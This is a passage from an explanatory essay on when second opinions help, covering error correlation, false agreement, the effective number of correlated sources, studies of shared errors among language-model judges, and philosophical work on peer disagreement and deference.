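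These figures apply to someone who is safe as long as either source is right, as with a reactor that shuts down if either of two systems detects danger. Littlewood and colleagues note that a majority vote of three sources can be less reliable when they use different methods than when they all use the same one, even if every method has the same failure rate. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best three.

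It is hard to show that two methods have opposite weaknesses, because measuring the covariance between their failures takes many attempts by each method at the same cases. In the 2026 missile experiment, many programs failed on exactly the same tests even though the languages and agent systems used to write them had different names and makers. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative one in another experiment, with 13 programs by one method and 29 by the other, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. Zavala and Huhns (2008) mention experiments in which different procedures for finding software faults also worked better together than they would have if they had failed independently.

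Without such data, an asker can look for a reason why two sources should fail on different cases. Bishop describes one from a follow-up to the reactor project, in which researchers switched faults on and off to see which caused joint failures. Some pairs of faults never did, because one fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so at least one program always gave the right answer. The same would hold for two doctors if one sometimes reported a tumour that wasn't there but never missed one, and the other sometimes missed a tumour but never reported a false one. Like the two students who never made the same mistake, these doctors would be right whenever they agreed.

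## How much shared error takes away

A doctor who answers yes or no can be wrong in only one way, so two doctors who are both wrong must agree. This is *false agreement*, and the patient cannot see it because nobody has objected. How often it happens depends on how often each source errs and on the *error correlation*, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it as

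false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation. The first term is how often both sources would err if their errors were independent. The second is the extra overlap that comes from erring on the same cases, and it is negative if they tend to err on different ones.

False agreement cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates, because it requires both sources to be wrong. Suppose the first source is wrong 10 per cent of the time (p₁ = 0.10) and the second 5 per cent. The table also shows *coverage*, the share of the first source's errors that the second reveals by disagreeing, which is 1 − (false agreement)/p₁.

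| Error correlation | False agreement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 75% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 50% |

So false agreement can vary tenfold without any change in either source's accuracy. Coverage also depends on which source gives the first opinion. If it is the one that errs 5 per cent of the time, the other reveals 90 per cent of its errors when the two sources' errors are independent and none when they overlap as much as possible. Gorbett and colleagues always count the errors of the more accurate source, so their coverage figures match this case.

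The correlation is easy to misread on its own. With these error rates, it cannot exceed 0.69, because the first source makes mistakes that the second does not. If the two sources never made the same mistake, the second would reveal all of the first's errors, yet the correlation would be only −0.08, its lowest possible value.

### The operation again

The patient with the tumour may gain from asking even when coverage is low. Her first doctor, who is right 70 per cent of the time, had said "malignant". Asking a second doctor, who is right 90 per cent of the time and whose errors are independent of the first's, was worth 3.8.

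Now suppose the second doctor is just as accurate but errs only where the first doctor does. Of 1,000 patients in her position, 700 have a malignant tumour, and he confirms all 700 diagnoses. The other 300 have a benign tumour. He makes all 100 of his mistakes among them and corrects the first doctor in the remaining 200 cases.

| Out of 1,000 patients | Independent errors | Second errs only where the first does |
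|---|---|---|
| Needless operations he prevents | 270 | 200 |
| Needless operations he also recommends | 30 | 100 |
| Malignant tumours he calls benign | 70 | 0 |
| Value of asking, if a needless operation costs 40 and a missed malignancy 100 | 3.8 | 8 |
| Value of asking, if a needless operation costs 100 and a missed malignancy 60 | 22.8 | 20 |

Coverage falls from 90 to 67 per cent, but with the original costs the value of asking more than doubles, because he no longer makes any mistaken objections, where before he made 70.

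With the costs in the last row, the value falls instead. A simple formula covers both cases. Let N be the cost of a needless operation, M the cost of a missed malignancy and f the rate of false agreement. If the patient would have the operation without asking, and does what the second doctor says if she asks, then

value of asking = N(p₁ − f) − M(p₂ − f)

The first part is her gain from his corrections, and the second is her loss from his mistaken objections. If the result is negative, asking is worth nothing. His total number of mistakes is fixed, so each extra mistake he shares with the first doctor removes one correction and one mistaken objection. Correlation therefore helps her if a missed malignancy is worse than a needless operation, and harms her if it is less bad. If the two are equally bad, correlation makes no difference, because she follows the second doctor either way and he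 is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

When someone wants a check before an irreversible act, shared errors usually do harm. For the conservationist with the moth, releasing an insect that eats native plants is far worse than needlessly keeping a harmless one in its cage. A colleague who shares her errors is likely to miss the danger when she does. He will also raise fewer false alarms, but those would have done little harm.

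When both doctors are right 70 per cent of the time, and the losses are 20 for a missed malignancy and 40 for a needless operation, a second opinion is worth 4.2 if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, it is worth 4.2 × (1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 halves its value. At a correlation of 1, the second doctor always agrees with the first, so his opinion is worthless whatever the losses are.

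### The effective number of sources

Estimates such as a walking time or a price can be wrong by different amounts, so the correlation between them has to take account of the size and direction of each error. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources with correlated errors is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give their formula for n sources that are all equally correlated:

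effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each estimate has an error with variance σ² and no steady bias, the average of n of them has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

| Error correlation | Two sources | Ten sources | Any number of sources, at most |
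|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The last column is 1/ρ, the upper limit on how many independent opinions a group of correlated ones can equal. At a correlation of 0.4 the limit is 2.5, so a person who consulted any number of experts would still learn less than she would from three independent ones.

Human experts give similar answers. Broomell and Budescu report an average correlation of 0.60 between the annual page-sales forecasts of 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine. Other studies they list found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Broomell and Budescu suggest that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. But these are correlations between judgements, not errors, and good judges agree partly because they are right. Putting these figures into the formula would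 understate how useful the experts are.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the errors of 15 AI models that made rough estimates of quantities. Two models' average errors on a question had a correlation of 0.83. A few extreme questions inflated that figure, and measures that limit their influence gave 0.60 to 0.69. At a correlation of 0.65, fifteen such models would be worth about one and a half independent ones.

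### Shared errors in language models

Language models are convenient for this kind of measurement because researchers can ask each one the same thousands of questions without showing it the others' answers. Many of the tests are multiple-choice, so two models can both be wrong and still disagree. They falsely agree only when they give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore separates how often two models fail on the same question from how often they give the same wrong answer when they do.

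*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the models had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

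Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, so comparing their answers would almost never have exposed those errors. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

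A tempting wrong answer can have this effect on its own. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote did not always select it.

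Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to yes-or-no errors. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the answer most of 100 people had given for each pair as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above 2.6.

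All nine models agreed on 319 of the pairs, and they were right on 90.9 per cent of those. If their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member 71.8 per cent. On two similar sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

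Some of these answers may have been wrongly counted as errors. Kohli deliberately included many pairs about which people disagreed, and for those the most common human answer is not always the only reasonable one. But even on the pairs where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the effective number was only 2.7.

Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.46. Changing the wording of the question had almost no effect, and more elaborate ways of combining the votes helped little. Even when Kohli used the correct answers to give better models more weight, the reliable methods recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy that the panel had lost through shared errors.

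The difficulty function predicts some overlap, because certain pairs are hard for every model. Kohli tested this by sorting the pairs into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, and simulating models that erred independently within each group. The simulated panel was right about 94 per cent of the time, so difficulty of this kind explains only a small part of the shared error. The models may still have hard cases of their own that human disagreement does not reveal.

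### Comparing models with people

Kohli estimated that panels of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same questions, about twice as many as the models. No panel of people answered all the questions together, so he simulated one by drawing ten answers to each question at random from the 100 available. The simulated panel was therefore a new group of people for each question, whereas a real panel would keep the same members, with their particular habits, throughout.

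Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same three kinds of question. By Kohli's measure, the larger panel was still worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes. They also tested how well the panel reproduced the spread of human answers, for example 60 people choosing one answer and 40 another, and found that it did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. On a third measure, how varied the models' departures from the human answers were, the panel matched 4.2 to 6.5 people. Which effective number to use therefore depends on the panel's purpose. The first measure applies when someone wants the right answer, and the second when they want to predict how opinion will divide.

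### Models from different companies

A common remedy is to take the second opinion from a different company's model. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models from five families, each a series of models from one developer. For every possible pair, they counted how often both models accepted the same false claim. They measured a model's verdict both by its own yes or no and by a *probe*, a simple classifier they had trained to tell from the model's internal activity whether a claim was true.

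With one type of probe, pairing across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent of false claims. With a second type of probe, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose from 8.4 per cent within families to 8.9 per cent across them. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether its members came from the same family.

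The formula for false agreement explains most of this. Suppose two readers each accept 21 per cent of false claims, roughly the average for the first type of probe. Lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 10.4 to 8.7 per cent. Lowering both error rates to 15 per cent while leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it further, to 6.8 per cent, because the error rates affect both terms of the formula and the correlation affects only one. Higher accuracy also explains why the probes shared fewer errors than the models' own answers did (9.1 against 13.3 per cent, when both labelled the same share of claims true), although the probes' errors were at least as correlated.

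Kohli also found that knowing which companies made two models is a poor guide to their independence. The three most correlated pairs in his panel each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Measuring the overlap on cases with known answers is a better guide. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate models and, by replacing at most two, always found a panel that was more accurate and more varied on the questions used for the search. The models they removed were among the six most accurate and largely repeated one another, while the replacements ranked 15th or lower.

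### A correlated panel that beat all its members

A panel can still be useful when its judges share errors. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used a panel at Amazon to check product descriptions in four languages. Each judge read a description and decided whether a stated detail, such as a silver finish, was correct, incorrect or impossible to tell. The panel had 21 judges: seven models, each run with three different sets of instructions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. The majority was still right 95.2 per cent of the time, compared with 92.1 per cent for the best single judge.

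The comparison favours the panel somewhat. Another AI system generated the descriptions, each with an intended answer. When the panel's majority matched that answer, Scarinci and colleagues accepted it without a human check, which happened in 88.9 per cent of cases. An expert reviewed 400 of those cases and overturned 12, from which the researchers estimated that about 2.4 per cent of the accepted answers were wrong. The panel had been scored as correct on all of them. If the best judge was right in half of these wrongly accepted cases, the panel's lead shrinks from three points to about one.

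Even so, this panel gained much more from voting than Kohli's panel, which had nearly the same effective number. Kohli's judges were wrong 32 per cent of the time on average, and their majority was wrong 28 per cent of the time. At Amazon, voting reduced the error rate from about 12 per cent for an average judge to 5 per cent.

An average correlation describes pairs of judges, but a majority vote fails when more than half of the judges are wrong at once. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) distinguishes disagreement that helps a vote from disagreement that hurts it. Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question. If one is wrong, the average error is a third but the majority is right, so the vote has corrected a mistake. If two are wrong, the average error is two-thirds but the majority is wrong, so the vote has overruled a correct judge. Two panels can disagree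 equally often but differ in which case is more common. Amazon's judges were usually right, so most of their disagreements were probably of the first kind.

Averages over pairs of models can also hide problems that every model gets wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 per cent), so no method of choosing among their answers could have solved those 17. A statistical model fitted to the overlap in errors between pairs predicted half as many such problems.

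Small panels rarely beat their best member. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) tried every group of three models on three tests, and the majority beat the strongest member in 10, 5 and 0.6 per cent of groups. In Amazon's results, three judges based on different models were right 91.8 per cent of the time on average, just below the best single judge. Three judges based on one model with different instructions were right 89.9 per cent of the time, and their errors were more correlated (0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges based on different models).

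Someone who knows exactly how errors overlap can sometimes do much better than a vote. Lundberg, in *The Importance of Expertise in Group Decisions*, points out that three people who are each wrong more often than right can reveal the truth with certainty if their errors depend on one another in the right way. For example, if exactly one of the three is right in each case, the minority answer is always correct. But an asker could learn how the errors overlap only from a long record of cases in which she later found out who was right.

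### Finding shared errors without the answers

Measuring false agreement normally requires cases with known answers, which an asker often lacks. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without them. They asked both models about each claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and the asker can tell this without knowing which one is false. If both models accept the two claims, they must have made the same mistake.

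Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and on 10 of them both accept the false claim. On 6 of those 10, both also accept the true one. These contradictions prove that the models agree on a false claim in at least 6 per cent of pairs, but the actual figure is 10 per cent. On the other 4, both accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a *shared flip*. Each model's answers are consistent, so a shared flip looks the same as both models being right.

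No further analysis of the same answers can close this gap. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" on one of those pairs would turn the shared flip into a shared correct verdict without changing the models' answers. Without outside information, the only guaranteed upper limit on false agreement is the rate at which the models agree on accepting some claim, which is usually far too high to be useful. Statistical methods that estimate error rates from patterns of agreement can give a lower figure, but they typically assume that errors are independent given the truth, which makes shared errors look like correct answers. On a set of film reviews, one such estimate was meant as an upper limit but fell below the actual rate of false agreement for most pairs of models.

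How much the contradictions reveal depends on the models. Many language models tend to answer yes, so they often contradict themselves. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this tendency, contradictions exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the false agreement in the models' own answers, depending on the set of questions. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, the range was 5 to 77 per cent. A source that has learned to be consistent will seldom contradict itself even when it is wrong, so this test is weakest for the sources that seem most trustworthy. The test also requires the claims in each pair to be real opposites, because if both are true, two models that accept both have made no mistake.

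The hiker can try this on two friends who have copies of her old map, which shows a bridge that is now gone. She asks each of them on Monday whether the bridge is standing and on Friday whether it is gone. Both answer yes on Monday and no on Friday, so their answers are consistent but wrong.

Low confidence can also help identify shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two probes had both accepted and ranked them by the confidence of the less confident probe. Among the least certain tenth, 23 per cent were false, compared with 10 per cent of all the claims both probes accepted. An asker with time to check only a few points of agreement should start with those where either adviser was unsure. This does not help find mistakes that both advisers make confidently.

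## What agreement and disagreement justify

Two opinions that agree can justify more confidence than either one alone. Suppose two doctors use different tests to examine the patient whose tumour had an even chance of being malignant, and each puts the probability of malignancy at 70 per cent. If the tests err independently given the truth, the patient should be about 84 per cent sure that the tumour is malignant, which is higher than the average of the two estimates.

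Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call this effect *synergy*. It occurs when hearing other people's opinions takes someone's confidence outside the range of all the opinions, including her own. Their rule is to multiply odds. A probability of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3, and 7/3 × 7/3 gives odds of 49 to 9, or 84 per cent. For two probabilities p and q, the combined probability is

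pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Each doctor started from even odds and ran a test that moved them to 7 to 3. Neither saw the other's result, but the patient can use both.

In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor is 97 per cent sure of the right dose of a drug. An equally qualified colleague works it out separately and is 96 per cent sure of the same dose. Averaging the two percentages would make the first doctor slightly less confident, even though his colleague agreed with him. Multiplying their odds would make him 99.9 per cent confident.

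Unlike multiplying, averaging probabilities also gives results that depend on the order of the conversations. Someone who starts at 0.3, meets a friend at 0.5 and then another at 0.8, and averages each time, ends at 0.6. If she meets them in the opposite order, she ends at 0.525.

The multiplication rule is a shortcut. To do a full Bayesian calculation, the asker would need to know how likely the adviser was to give each possible answer if the claim were true and if it were false, which nobody knows about a person they have just met. The shortcut matches the full calculation if, for example, a doctor is twice as likely to report 0.8 as 0.4 when the tumour is malignant, and twice as likely to report 0.2 as 0.6 when it is benign.

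### When the advisers share evidence

Synergy shrinks if the doctors relied partly on the same evidence, because multiplying their odds counts that evidence twice. To correct for this, the asker divides the product by the odds that the shared evidence alone supports.

| Probability from the shared evidence alone | Combined probability when both doctors say 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 |
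| 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 |

In the third row, neither doctor found anything new, so their agreement adds nothing. In the last row, both started at 0.8 and separately found something reassuring. A patient who combines their findings should be less worried than either of them. To interpret an agreement, she therefore needs to know where the advisers started as well as where they ended. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of friends planning a beach day in Southern California, where four days in five are sunny. A friend who puts the chance of sun on Saturday at 80 per cent tells the others nothing new.

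Advisers who have already talked to each other cause a similar problem. Suppose two friends each start at 0.6, compare notes and both move to 0.69. A third person at 0.8 who multiplies her odds by both friends' new odds reaches 0.95. She should reach only 0.9, because each friend's new figure already includes the other's evidence. One correction is to raise each adviser's odds to a power below one before multiplying. If five correlated advisers are worth three independent ones, the power is 3/5, and five reports of 0.7 justify a confidence of 0.93 instead of 0.99. Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether any simple formula handles correlation well in general.

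The rule can also fail when the advisers are estimating a chance. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads two times in three, and two people each put the probability of heads at 0.6. Multiplying their odds gives a probability of 0.69, which is too high for either coin. The rule works if they apply it to which coin they have. Each is 60 per cent sure that the coin is biased, so together they should be 69 per cent sure. The probability of heads is then about 0.62.

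### Two shares of one bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, considers what to believe when equally reliable people disagree. He imagines five people who split a restaurant bill evenly after adding a 20 per cent tip. One works out in her head that each share is $43, but her friend gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is tired or has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks that each should now consider the two answers about equally likely. Similarly, if two watches of the same make and age showed 4:10 and 4:20, neither owner would have reason to trust their own watch over the other.

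Most philosophers accept this verdict about the bill, but they disagree about the reason for it and about which other cases it covers. According to the *equal weight view*, which Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, also defends, a person should give an equal's conclusion the same weight as her own. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Before the bill arrived, each friend thought that if they disagreed, either was equally likely to be wrong.
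2. Nothing has happened since then to show which of them is wrong. Each now has a calculation that seems convincing, but both expected that.
3. Neither may use her own calculation as evidence that the other's is mistaken.
4. So each should still think that they are equally likely to be wrong.

*Steadfast* views allow a person to keep her opinion in at least some disagreements of this kind. The philosopher Richard Foley, whom Christensen quotes, rejects the third premise. He thinks we have some reason to trust other people because their minds are like ours, but we lose this reason when they disagree with us, "because, by my lights, the person has become unreliable". Christensen replies that the disagreement is just as much evidence that we have made a mistake ourselves.

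Elga objects in *Reflection and disagreement* that such views let people raise their opinion of their own reliability without justification. Suppose one of the friends gives her own answer a 60 per cent chance of being right whenever they disagree. After 20 disagreements, she would estimate that she had been right 12 times and her friend eight. She could conclude that she was the better of the two at arithmetic without checking a single answer.

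Another steadfast argument starts from the premise that the same evidence can support more than one level of confidence. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, describes two people with the same evidence, one 70 per cent confident of a hypothesis and the other slightly less. If both levels of confidence are reasonable, and both people know it, he sees no reason for either to change theirs. Defenders of equal weight can reply that a body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence. Kelly calls this the *uniqueness thesis* and considers it false.

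Christensen replies with a case in which two doctors have the same evidence and are considering two theories of a patient's illness. One doctor is 65 per cent confident of theory A and the other is 65 per cent confident of theory B, because they weigh simplicity and fit with the data differently. Theory A calls for an excruciating treatment. Christensen argues that the first doctor would be wrong to prescribe it while admitting that his colleague's opinion is just as well supported. Kelly's argument is plausible for small differences in confidence that would not change what anyone does, but it offers little help when the difference decides the treatment.

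Kelly's own position is the *total evidence view*. He accepts that an equal's opinion is evidence, but holds that what a person should believe depends on everything she knows, including the evidence they both started with. That evidence may favour one side even when their opinions cancel out. The person who read it correctly may then move less than halfway toward the other's opinion, and the other should move more than halfway toward hers.

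### Judging the other person without the disputed reasoning

The third premise of the equal weight argument is a version of the principle Christensen calls *Independence* in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. Under this principle, someone deciding how much another person's opinion should count must set aside the reasoning that led to their own. Without it, a layperson could dismiss every expert in a field by saying that they must be unreliable, since they had reached the wrong answer.

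Kelly objects that the equal weight view is too lenient on bad reasoning. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.2 for some claim, and one person puts it at 0.2 and another at 0.8. If they split the difference, both end at 0.5, even though the first read the evidence better. In a second case, two people start at 0.7 and 0.9. They meet at 0.8, which seems justified on the equal weight view, although the evidence still supports 0.2.

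Christensen agrees that Wrong and Wronger end up with unreasonable beliefs. In his view, they have responded properly to one piece of evidence, their disagreement, but this doesn't correct their earlier mistakes. He also denies that Right and Wrong are in the same position when both are at 0.5. Right began with the correct answer and then reasonably took account of misleading evidence. Wrong has two reasons to move down, the original evidence and Right's opinion, and has not moved far enough.

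Kelly could answer that the opinions of Right and Wrong balance each other, so the original evidence should keep Right's credence below 0.5. Christensen thinks this is correct for an outsider, but not for Right herself. He imagines a drug trial in which there is a 50 per cent chance that he has taken a pill that impairs his algebra without his noticing. He should doubt his answer to an algebra problem, while an onlooker who solves the same problem can ignore the pill. Similarly, Wrong's disagreement is evidence that Right may have made a mistake, and Right cannot use her own conclusion to check her own reasoning.

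This seems a good defence of equal weight as advice. On Kelly's view, Right should move less than Wrong, but each believes she is Right, so they could follow it only if they already knew who had made the mistake. The objection still matters in practice, because it is a reason to go back to the original evidence if there is time. If two readings of a scan are both bad, a compromise between them is no better, but reading the scan a third time might give a better result.

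Independence also permits more confidence than it may seem to. Suppose the friend says that each share of the bill is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Independence rules out relying on the disputed calculation, but it allows facts about how reliable a method is. One can therefore reject her answer, because comparing a share with the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, whoever does it.

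The same reasoning applies to someone who works out her $43 on paper, checks it several times with a calculator, and then hears that her friend did the same and got $45. Suppose people slip once in 100 mental calculations but only once in a million careful ones, and that the friend jokes about the answer once in 1,000 times. If the two disagree after mental arithmetic, she is 52 per cent likely to be right, but if they disagree after careful checking, this rises to 99.9 per cent, because a joke is then far more likely than a slip and she knows that she isn't joking.

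Repeated disagreement can restore confidence in the same way. Christensen compares people to almanacs. Of these, 99 per cent are right about 98 per cent of facts, and the rest are right about only 1 per cent of facts. You know yours is one of the good ones. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it on a yes-or-no question, there is only about a 60 per cent chance that yours is right. If the two also disagree on the next two facts you look up, the stranger's is almost certainly one of the bad ones, and you can be more than 99 per cent sure that yours was right about the first question.

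Elga denies that equal weight requires people to suspend judgement about almost every interesting question, even though well-informed friends disagree about so many. In one of his examples, two people disagree about abortion and also about many related moral, religious and factual questions, so neither has much independent basis for judging the other an equal. Christensen thinks that some independent basis usually remains, such as the other person's intelligence and honesty, and that the pressure to change one's mind weakens gradually as the disagreement widens.

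The view also runs into a problem when people disagree about the view itself. Someone who compromises with every capable opponent would have to compromise with philosophers who reject equal weight. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) concludes that one should compromise on many subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement. This exception can look arbitrary, though it doesn't affect disputes about a bill or a tumour.

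### Letting someone else decide

An adviser who has your evidence and more deserves more weight than an equal. If two colleagues agree on a probability of 0.7, and one then collects more evidence and returns with 0.8, the other should adopt 0.8. If two colleagues collect evidence separately and both return with 0.8, a third who stayed behind at 0.7 should move to 0.87, since each has found something new.

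Elga calls an adviser whose judgement a person follows completely a *guru*. A person who has evidence the guru lacks should believe what the guru would believe if the guru had that evidence too. For example, a hiker might trust a ranger's judgement about a path but know that he hasn't heard about last night's storm. She should ask what he would think if he had.

In *Deference Done Better* (2021), the philosopher Kevin Dorst and four colleagues worked out when a person should let someone else make her decisions. They call the condition *total trust*. For any quantity X and any number t, it requires that

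E[X | the adviser's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t

where E is the asker's own expectation. If she learned only that the adviser's estimate was at least t, her own would be at least t too. To see the link with decisions, let X be how much better operating is than waiting, and let t be zero. The adviser chooses the operation when she estimates that X is at least zero. An asker who trusts her totally would then estimate the same, and so would not want to overrule her. Dorst and colleagues proved that this works for any number of options. A person totally trusts an adviser exactly when, for every possible decision, she expects the adviser's choice to serve her at least as well as any single act she could pick herself.

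Rules of deference stricter than total trust require the asker to adopt the adviser's exact probability. These rules fail when the adviser is unsure whether her own opinion deserves that much deference, as sensible advisers often are, but total trust allows for such doubt.

This condition is still demanding, and an adviser can be useful without meeting it. Suppose a doctor is overconfident. When he puts the probability of malignancy at 0.9, it is really 0.6, and when he puts it at 0.1, it is really 0.4. With the losses used earlier, the patient should have the operation whenever the probability is above 0.29. Letting the doctor decide would be a mistake, because he would decide against operating when the probability was really 0.4. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5, and she could safely follow him every time. Someone with one decision to make needs to trust her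 adviser only on that decision.

### The argument over modesty

Gregory Lewis, a doctor and researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, disagreed in 2017 about how far people should defer to experts. Lewis defended *epistemic modesty*, which means treating your own view as one of many held by capable people, and usually accepting what the experts think. He distinguished between what a person would conclude from her own reasoning and what she should believe all things considered. She can keep investigating an unpopular idea and tell others how it looks to her, while betting on the consensus.

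Lewis would accept exceptions if expert communities went wrong often enough for a thoughtful outsider to do better in many cases, and if the outsider could tell which cases those were. He doubts both. He finds that specialists in several fields, including decision theory and the study of free will, have not been impressed by the answers that Yudkowsky's circle prefers. He admits that many of these questions have no agreed answer, so the specialists could be the ones who are wrong.

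Yudkowsky objects to modesty mainly because it discards evidence. A person who has studied common reasoning errors and practised avoiding them should take that into account when she judges her own reliability. Under modesty, as he understands it, she can count herself only as someone who thinks she reasons well, a group that includes every crank. He argues that the same rule would make people doubt that they are awake, since many dreamers also think they are awake. It would also require atheists to move towards the majority view that God exists. If atheists may refuse, they are already using their own judgement about whom to follow.

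He does not oppose deferring to particular people. He once spent about two months writing a lesson on *sunk costs*, money and effort that can't be recovered, although a colleague had advised him to improvise one and see what happened. The lesson failed, and afterward he was reluctant to disagree with her when she had already heard his reasons.

Yudkowsky is right that nobody can choose whom to follow without using her own judgement, but this doesn't show that she is good at finding the exceptions. Independence allows someone to trust her answer of $43 because she checked it with a calculator, and Yudkowsky's appeal to training has the same form. But people have tested calculators against known answers. An asker who wants to overrule a field of experts would need a comparable record of earlier cases in which she did so and later learned who was right.

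### Acting on a disagreement

Someone who asks for a second opinion may have to act before she knows who is right. The simplest response is to average the two answers, which suits quantities. Kelly describes two equally reliable thermometers that read 68 and 72 degrees. If the true temperature is 71, the average of the readings is off by one degree, while a reading picked at random is off by two on average. Larrick and Soll described this as bracketing, because the readings fall on either side of the truth. Even when both readings fall on the same side, averaging does no worse on average than picking one at random.

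Following the source with the better record can beat averaging if the difference in quality is large enough. Suppose two thermometers are unbiased and the better one has a typical error (standard deviation) of two degrees.

| Typical error of the worse thermometer | Error correlation | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 degrees | 0 | 1.8 degrees |
| 4 degrees | 0 | 2.2 degrees |
| 3 degrees | 0.5 | 2.2 degrees |

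The average beats the better thermometer only in the first row. If the other thermometer is much worse, or tends to be wrong in the same direction, ignoring it is better. But the asker has to know which thermometer is better, and a short record may mislead her. People also tend to give advice too little weight, so someone who trusts her own record more than a colleague's should check that she actually has a record.

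Averaging is less useful when only one answer can be right. If the two friends compromise on $44, they choose a figure that both calculations rule out. Asking for reasons would help more, because both people could then check the calculations instead of judging who is more reliable. Suppose the bill was $179. With a 20 per cent tip, each share is $42.96, which rounds up to $43. If the friend says she added 25 per cent, which makes each share $44.75 and rounds up to $45, they have found the mistake.

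People who cannot settle a disagreement can choose an act that is easy to undo. If they disagree about whether each owes $43 or $45, each could put in $45 and take back $2 later if the lower figure is right. The two doctors cannot average their treatments, but their disagreement may still decide which one to try. Suppose each treatment saves the patient only if the theory behind it is true. At 65 per cent confidence in theory A, the excruciating treatment based on it gives him the better chance. If both doctors move to 50 per cent, the treatments are equally likely to save him, and they should choose the one that hurts less.

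### When another review is worth having

The remaining option is to ask a third person, which courts do systematically. *Second Opinions and Institutional Design* (2011) observes that people have justified judicial review and two-chamber legislatures as ways of obtaining a second opinion. In *Appellate Panels and Second Opinions*, Levmore proposes that in most cases a single judge should review the lower court's decision, and that a second appeal judge should join only if the first wants to reverse it. Because the trial judge's opinion also counts, the decision is then two to one.

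For example, suppose every judge is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. The table compares four ways of handling 1,000 cases.

| Procedure | Right decisions | Reviews by appeal judges |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 700 | 0 |
| One appeal judge, who has the last word | 700 | 1,000 |
| One appeal judge, and another if the first would reverse | 784 | 1,420 |
| Three appeal judges, who ignore the trial judge's opinion | 784 | 3,000 |

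An appeal judge with the final decision does not improve accuracy here, because she introduces as many mistakes as she corrects. Levmore's procedure is as accurate as the panel of three and needs fewer than half as many reviews.

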